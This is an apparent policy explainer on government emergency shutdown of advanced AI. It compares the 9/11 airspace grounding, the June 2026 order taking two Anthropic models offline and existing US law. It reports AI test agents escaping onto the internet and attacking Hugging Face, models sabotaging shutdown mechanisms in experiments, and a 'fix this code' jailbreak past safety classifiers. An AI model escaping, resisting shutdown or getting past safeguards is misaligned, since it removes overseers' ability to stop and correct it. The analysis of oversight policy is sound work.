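# Whether governments could shut down advanced AI in an emergency

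## What a shutdown lever would have to do, and how grounding aircraft compares

A shutdown lever for advanced AI would be a standing set of legal powers, technical means and rehearsed procedures that let a government stop AI systems quickly. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch". Its advocates have in mind emergencies that range from criminals using a company's model to break into computer networks, up to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

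Governments could build an off-switch for AI without shutting anything down. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that seeks an international agreement to hold off superintelligence, made this point in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, transcribed by openparliament.ca. He uses "off-switch" to mean the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on AI if the political will ever appears.

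Some of that capability may already exist. In June 2026, an order from the United States government led the company Anthropic to take two of its models offline within hours. How much further a government could go depends on what an AI system physically consists of and who possesses it.

### What there is to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer creates it in a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. Software feeds it text and other data, measures how far its output is from what was wanted, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for following instructions or solving problems. The finished model is stored as a file of these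 numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

Running a finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. For a popular service, the developer loads many copies of the weights onto chips in several data centers, and users reach them over the internet. Some models work as agents, taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself only produces a request, such as to send an email or delete a file, and an ordinary program around it holds the passwords and carries out the request. Internal deployment is when developers use their models inside the company, including for AI research, whether or not the public has access.

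Control over all this is split. The developer holds the weights and the user accounts, but it often rents the chips from a cloud provider, which buys electricity from a utility and connects to the internet through network operators. The utility doesn't know which model its power is running. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has no single operator. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), "There's no single plug to pull"; companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines.

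### The grounding of 11 September 2001

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that a government can stop within hours. In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran American air traffic through 22 regional centers, and a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the flow. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, every aircraft above 10,000 feet had to transmit a unique transponder signal that told controllers its identity and altitude.

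Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and another at 9:03. New York's regional center closed its own airspace two minutes later. At 9:25, the FAA's Command Center ordered a nationwide ban on takeoffs while executives at headquarters were still discussing one. At 9:42, the Command Center learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 did so without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account from the US National Archives, gives 12:16 p.m. as the time the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights. But AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, found official counts of both 4,546 and 4,873 aircraft, and field reports of landings as late as 2:07 p.m.

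It was Sliney's first day on the job. He later testified to the 9/11 Commission that he believed he had the authority to give both orders. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed, and pointed out that the Command Center stopped departures somewhere almost every day, though never on that scale. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta had meanwhile telephoned the FAA with the same instruction, according to his testimony in *Senate Hearing 107-1121*. No one had to settle who was formally in charge, because everyone who might have been in charge wanted the same thing.

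These people had not rehearsed it either. There was a Cold War plan for clearing the skies, called SCATANA, but AIN reports that FAA officials were probably unaware of it. Following it exactly would have done harm. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded North American air defense, testified that the plan gave the military control of an airspace its radars could not manage with four to five thousand planes aloft. It also required switching off the navigation aids that pilots needed to land, so he put a modified version into effect. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes a practice drill in 1962 in which controllers got 319 military jets, launched from unannounced locations, to land within 49 minutes in Canada and 72 in the United States. But that was 39 years earlier, and it probably contributed little to what happened in 2001.

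A better explanation is that only the scale of the order was new. One agency directed all the controllers, who knew which aircraft they were handling and could speak to each by radio, and every pilot already knew how to land. In *Looking Back on 9/11*, Kraus also describes an operations center that ran around the clock and opened a conference line to airlines, other agencies and the White House. Anyone with a radar screen could watch the result. Snopes's *Does This Video Show US Air Traffic on Sept. 11, 2001?* confirms that NASA later turned the FAA's data into an animation with a running count of planes in the air. And a parked aircraft is safe, so nobody had to rush the restart. Mineta announced a gradual reopening two days later and required a search of airports and airplanes before flights resumed.

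Two limits of the grounding matter for AI. It depended on help from Canada, where Transport Canada turned back 270 flights over the Atlantic and took in another 224, carrying more than 33,000 passengers. More importantly, the order worked only on pilots who obeyed it. Hijackers had switched off the transponders on three of the four planes they seized. American 77 flew toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes, and United 93 stayed in the air for 21 minutes after the order to land, until it crashed during a passenger revolt. The FAA also didn't join the Pentagon's emergency conference call until 48 minutes after it began. Controllers could reach pilots because they talked to them all day, but the agencies rarely needed their link to one another, and it failed.

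### Seven parts, and a clock

Take the aviation case apart and seven things turn out to have been necessary. A shutdown lever for AI would need all of them.

1. Trigger: evidence that justifies a stop, in front of someone who can recognize it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers still have no shared, usable definition of "loss of control", although the phrase already appears in legislation.
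2. Authority: an official with the legal power to order the stop.
3. Addressees: a current list of the people who can carry it out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes among its requirements a rule for deciding which data centers need monitoring in the first place.
4. Channel: a way to reach each addressee at any hour, and for the addressee to check that the order is genuine.
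5. Execution: technical means that work, and staff who know how to use them.
6. Verification: evidence that the activity has stopped everywhere.
7. Restart: conditions for switching back on, and someone to judge whether developers have met them.

The fourth part needs authentication because a lever that anyone can pull can be used as a weapon. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

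Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues more generally that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, and that the image of a red button hides most of the work. Of 1,213 incidents of AI harm that he analyzed, about 80 percent ended without anyone stopping the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority, while with vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the means were mostly lacking. Two language models classified these incidents, and we can't infer from them how a government would perform in a national emergency. Still, the split suggests that the problem is neither purely legal nor purely technical.

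The seven parts also have to work fast enough. Response time is the time from recognizing an emergency to confirming that the dangerous activity has stopped, and it has five components:

response time = recognizing + deciding + ordering + executing + verifying

Recognition time is counted from the first sign of trouble. On September 11, 2001, the order to land came 56 minutes after the first impact. Landing the aircraft and confirming that the sky was empty took another two hours and 34 minutes, so the physical work of landing took up most of the time.

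In an AI emergency, unlike the grounding of aircraft, finding out what is going on may well take longer than acting on it. It can take days, while closing an account takes seconds. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company was testing and meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, Perez reports. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to Axios, responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This limits how long they can take to decide, but it doesn't help in an emergency that sets off no alarm. How short the response time has to be depends on how fast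 AI capabilities might rise during a takeoff, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI's own work on AI.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Unlike an aircraft, software can be in a thousand places at once, so stopping it in one may leave it running in the others. Verifying a shutdown is also much harder for AI than it was for aviation. Controllers grounding flights in 2001 could see how many planes were still in the air, but nobody has an equivalent count of the copies of a model's weights.

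The planes would also have landed anyway. Fuel runs out within hours, so a ban on takeoffs alone would have emptied the sky by the end of the day, whereas a data center keeps running for as long as it has power. This contrast is weaker for training runs, which engineers routinely interrupt and resume from saved copies, and stronger for models that other businesses have built into their own operations. Perez compares some stops to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the very release that the operators feared, so the law requires a safe sequence.

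Unlike an airliner, a capable AI system might also work against its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those setups were artificial. The comparable rate was about 16 percent in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, and nobody has measured how often it happens in ordinary use.

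Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until the surrounding program executes it, so revoking the program's credentials works whatever the model writes. This is less effective against an agent that has escaped onto the internet and perhaps stolen new credentials there. But the agent still has to run on chips somewhere. If nobody, including the agent, has copied the weights elsewhere, the developer can stop it by shutting down the model, provided the developer knows that the agent is its own. For four days in July, the developer didn't know that. The nearest counterpart in 2001 to such an agent is United 93, which hijackers controlled, rather than the 4,500 aircraft that landed when ordered to.

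### Different incidents, different switches

Officials therefore need more than one kind of stop. The most useful map so far comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, in *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), sort the options by intervention level, the layer at which someone stops a system. Each level has an intervention owner, who has technical control there and need not be the model's developer. Each also allows a range of actions, from surgical to blunt. Applied to the usual division of control in the industry, the scheme looks roughly like this:

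| Intervention level | Usual owner | Narrow action | Blunt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Suspend one account | Close the service to everyone |
| Model | Developer | Halt one agent | Withdraw the model from all servers |
| Chips | Cloud provider or developer | Disconnect one chip | Stop a whole cluster |
| Data center | Site operator | Shut down one hall | Shut down the site |
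| Power | Utility, or the site's own generators | Cut supply to one building | Cut supply to the site |
| Network | Network operators | Block one address | Disconnect the site |

Broad actions do more collateral damage, since a data center serves many customers unconnected to the emergency, but narrow actions require knowing what to target. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues note, blocking an internet address or an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader interventions at once and more coordination among the people who control them. Before giving an order, officials would have to know several things, most of which an air traffic controller could learn by looking at a screen: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that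 measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The difficulty of a shutdown depends as much on what officials want to stop as on the level at which they act. A public service is the easiest to stop, because the developer can close it centrally and any user can confirm that it is gone. A training run or an internal deployment has no outside users, so a government has to know that it exists and then get evidence from inside the company that it has stopped. Copies outside the developer's control are harder still. They include open-weight models, stolen weights and any copy that an AI system has transferred by itself. An order to the developer would not stop them, and a government would have to find the machines they run on before it could cut off chips, power or network access.

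## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the United States government forced two Anthropic models offline. They were the easiest kind of AI to shut down, a public service run by a single company. The government used export-control law, which gave it power only over foreigners' access, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

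Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos 5 for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past such safeguards.

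### From a phone call to a shutdown

The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). A couple of weeks before the June order, officials threatened export controls because a foreign organization they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos, according to Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked that access without any such threat.

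Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak while testing Fable. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

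Accounts of Friday morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern in which the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unspecified "national security threat." Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

The formal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the models would have to go offline and phoned Lutnick that night. Lutnick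 replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The withdrawal therefore took a little over four and a half hours from the letter, and more than a day from Jassy's call. That is longer than it took to clear US airspace in 2001, but much of the Friday evening was probably spent arguing, and shutting down the two services may have taken very little of it.

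The one-day figure may also overstate how fast the government can act. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, also drawing on the Post's reporting, raises the possibility that the directive was ready before the release. If so, officials had made part of the decision in advance, and they would take longer to respond to an emergency they hadn't anticipated.

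### Eighteen days to switch back on

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, where they worked on the problem with officials from several agencies, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted organizations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. On June 30 he wrote that the two models no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

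In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised earlier government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

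### How an export rule became an off-switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Export Administration Regulations, which specify what needs a license before it leaves the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. They cover physical goods and intangible "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

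A second rule, the deemed-export rule, applies inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology there to a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Sharing such technology with an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is therefore legally an export.

A new restriction would normally go through rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and invites comments. An "is informed" letter lets BIS avoid that delay by privately telling one company that a certain transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an early legal analysis of the order, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

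Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The other provision lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied this requirement to every foreigner worldwide, including British and Canadian customers, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

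Neither the order nor the law behind it forbids Americans to use a model in the United States. Anthropic closed the service to everyone because the order took effect immediately, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the government's letter included a threat of criminal and civil penalties. A developer that already verified its users' citizenship or residence could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans. The government therefore achieved a full shutdown with a power that covered only some users, which will get harder if AI companies start checking their customers' citizenship or residence.

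### What was the export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling.

The first is the model weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle the files. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

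Commerce might instead have been controlling the model's outputs. If a model explains how to build a tool for cyberattacks, the explanation could count as information necessary for developing a controlled item. This would cover dangerous answers but not recipes or tax advice. A ban on all foreign use then makes sense only as a precaution, assuming Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter's text doesn't support this reading either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the models and did not specify any controlled items that their outputs might help someone develop.

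The remaining reading is that any remote use of the running model by a foreigner counts as an export. Only this reading covers everything the order did, but it is the weakest of the three. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that technology is not "released" just because someone could access it, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code.

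Commerce could reply that enough access to a model can transfer part of its capability through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbot answers to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

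Congress has been considering a bill to fill the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests that most of the House thought BIS lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers. The sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that a model is a controlled item, and it would gain no power over Americans' use of the model.

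No court has settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he also doubts that remote use is an export. These doubts did not stop the shutdown on June 12, because Anthropic obeyed first and objected publicly that night. A company that sued first might have kept its models running while a judge considered the case.

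### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he refused, and they "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

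Anthropic disputes nearly all of it. The company says the government had tested Fable and approved its release, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added some flaws of their own, and asked for a security review. Fable refused, but it complied when they then asked it to "fix this code".

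Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is the most awkward part for the company and is missing from Rostoum's account. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

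These tests are fairly convincing about what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. They can't rule out that the same trick, taken further, would have unlocked more of Mythos's capabilities, which is roughly what Sacks alleged. But the government offered little to support that. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. When members of Congress asked BIS head Jeffrey Kessler in July whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

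Critics also charged that the government had singled out one company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the technique also works on GPT-5.5, yet Commerce took no action on that model. An administration official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos's capabilities, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. In late June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Officials therefore seem to have been applying a rough capability threshold, but they issued an order to Anthropic and only a request to OpenAI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order as vindicating his break with Anthropic, which makes it hard to rule out a grudge.

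### The order against the seven parts

The June order had some of the seven parts of a shutdown lever, and others were improvised. The trigger worked by luck, because Jassy had a call with the White House that day. Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a severity scale. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover.

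The order needed only one official's signature. Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios, and Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter, unlike an ordinary license decision, needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This makes the order faster to issue, but it is also where the order is most open to challenge. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

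The order was simple to direct and deliver because only one company was involved and the secretary could phone its chief executive. Amodei's return call also confirmed that the order was genuine, although nobody had planned it that way. Anthropic took the models offline itself, so the government didn't need access to any servers. It is unclear what the government would have done if the company had refused, beyond seeking penalties.

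Verifying that the public service was off was just as easy, since any customer could see that Fable was gone. Restart was the weakest part. Six days into the shutdown, the House members were still asking what criteria had to be met to lift the order and who would decide. American airspace began to reopen two days after the 2001 attacks, while the models stayed off for more than two weeks over one jailbreak.

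The order also left most of the AI system in place. Anthropic kept the weights, and staff who were American citizens or permanent residents could lawfully keep using both models inside the company. The letter restricted exports and transfers of the two named models but did not prohibit training runs. Anthropic built and tested its new classifier for Fable during those weeks, so it was presumably running the model the whole time.

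If the emergency had instead been inside Anthropic, with a model sabotaging research or copying itself to other machines, the same letter would have shut out the public but left the model running. It would also have barred foreign employees who might have helped stop the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that such a ban locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. This overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But even a much smaller share could include the people who know the system best. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, and then only for Mythos 5.

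### What it cost

Fable had been public for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to an older one. The withdrawal was therefore less disruptive than it would be for a model that businesses had relied on for a year. Still, Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Companies that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

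The reaction was harsher in allied countries. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The essay also notes the irony that the order made Anthropic disable AI systems on which allied governments depended, a week after the administration had directed its security agencies to ensure that no company could do the same to American forces. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, saw the order as a sign that the government no longer took its own AI export program seriously, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

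Competitors took advantage of the shutdown. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese laboratory promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence, which can only be true of the marketing, since nobody trains a frontier model overnight. But they are right that each surprise shutdown gives foreign customers a reason to prefer models they can download. An order to a developer can't withdraw those models, so frequent use of such orders would gradually make them ineffective.

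Analysts at the R Street Institute expect the government to use such orders often. They argue that the order is now a standing tool that any administration can use against any company that becomes inconvenient. Kessler made a similar point approvingly when he told the House committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release, which the president set up by executive order on June 2.

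### Proposals for a better process

CEPA's Rostoum wants the administration to say who decides that a threat is serious enough, how good the evidence must be, and what process they must follow. The Just Security essay calls for a more stable and legible system but doesn't design one. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, offers a much more detailed plan. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) asks Congress for a review agency and, separately, for a legal power to act on the agency's findings.

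New frontier models would go through a 30-day review before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and impose a temporary order, but would then have to issue a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review the orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The remedy would depend on the severity of the problem. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while moderate misuse might call for narrower access and more logging. A dangerous capability with weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions, and only an acute national-security threat would trigger an emergency order.

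The June jailbreak belongs on the lowest step by Anthropic's account, but near the top by Sacks's. The steps are little use unless someone both sides trust can establish the facts, so Rasser wants the agency as well as the power. He would build it around CAISI, but CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that an adequately equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

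Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough to assess a frontier model because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had run before release. This seems reasonable for a jailbreak, although it is slower than the response in June, when the models were offline about a day after Jassy's call. The process would be much less useful against something like July's escaped OpenAI agents, whose origin was unknown at first. The agency would also have no earlier tests of a model that its developer uses only internally and does not plan to release, because that model would not go through the pre-release review.

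## What existing United States law allows

The June order relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners may use. A president who wanted to stop Americans from training or running a model inside the United States would need a different power, and Congress has never passed a law designed for that.

The broadest survey of the alternatives is a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the executive branch could track and license chips, training runs and model releases without new legislation, and their short answer was no. An emergency stop requires less, since it may last only days and affect one company. But it has to work within hours, and the memorandum didn't assess how quickly each law could be used. The legal situation has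 also changed since July 2024.

In an emergency, the federal government might want to halt a training run at an American company, disconnect a data center from its power or network, or withdraw a deployed model from American users. Most federal emergency laws are poorly suited to these actions because Congress wrote them to keep factories, power plants and supply lines going. Powers to forbid an activity because it is dangerous are much rarer.

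### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president require a private company to fill certain orders before all others, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote the national defense. Presidents have delegated these powers to six departments. One of them, Commerce, covers the resources that the others don't, and these would include chips and cloud computing.

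Neither power requires a declared emergency, and Congress has widened "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense. He must also find that the defense need can't otherwise be met without serious disruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

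The priority power could stop a training run indirectly. An agency would place a top-rated order for computing time with the cloud provider, which would have to fill it before unrated orders, taking the chips away from the training run. Commerce's regulations normally give a company ten working days to accept or reject such an order, but this can be shortened to hours in a disaster. However, the government would need real work for the chips to do.

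Bullock and colleagues also consider a more direct use of Title I, in which Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models. They say this would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely, since no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

A wartime precedent suggests that the allocation power could reach further than its recent uses. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines by forbidding them to use materials or equipment to dig new ore. It acted under the wartime powers on which Congress later modeled Title I. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. An order forbidding a company to use advanced chips for training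 would have much the same form. But the Board closed the mines to free miners and machinery for metals the war effort needed. A president who halted a training run because the model was dangerous would not be conserving resources, and a court might well treat any claimed shortage as a pretext.

Mehra (2025) argues for a narrow reading of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In her view, the DPA exists to secure the supply of goods needed for defense, so any use of it on AI would need a concrete link to defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She was criticizing President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which used the DPA's information-gathering power to make developers report on training runs and safety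 tests.

Bullock and colleagues had already rejected the argument that the DPA covers production but never restriction. They wrote that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as injection molding. That is a good defense of a reporting rule but not of an order to stop manufacturing altogether, for which Mehra's reading is stronger.

The government's conduct in 2026 also fits her reading. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality would depend on exactly what the Pentagon demanded, because the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. Whether or not the threat was legal, its aim was to get more from the company. In October the president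 invoked the DPA to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists DPA money for a gas pipeline, transmission lines and 13 coal-fired power plants.

The DPA is in force, but only until December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The latest renewal was part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed on September 2, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could issue no new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it. In April, the responsible House committee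 voted 41 to 0 for a five-year renewal that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, a president facing an AI emergency would have to take one extra step, signing an emergency declaration, before using the power.

Section 708, which doesn't expire, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues point out that such an agreement could cover a joint pause in training. It would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and it would be slow to set up. The agreement for medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. Section 705, the information power that Biden used, is more useful in a crisis. It lets officials inspect premises and records,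 so they could find out where a training run is happening and perhaps check that it has stopped.

### Electricity emergencies

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act at once, without notice or a hearing, after determining that an electricity emergency exists. The qualifying causes are broad and include sudden demand, shortages of power or fuel, and "other causes". The remedies are limited to ways of supplying power. The secretary may require temporary connections and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency.

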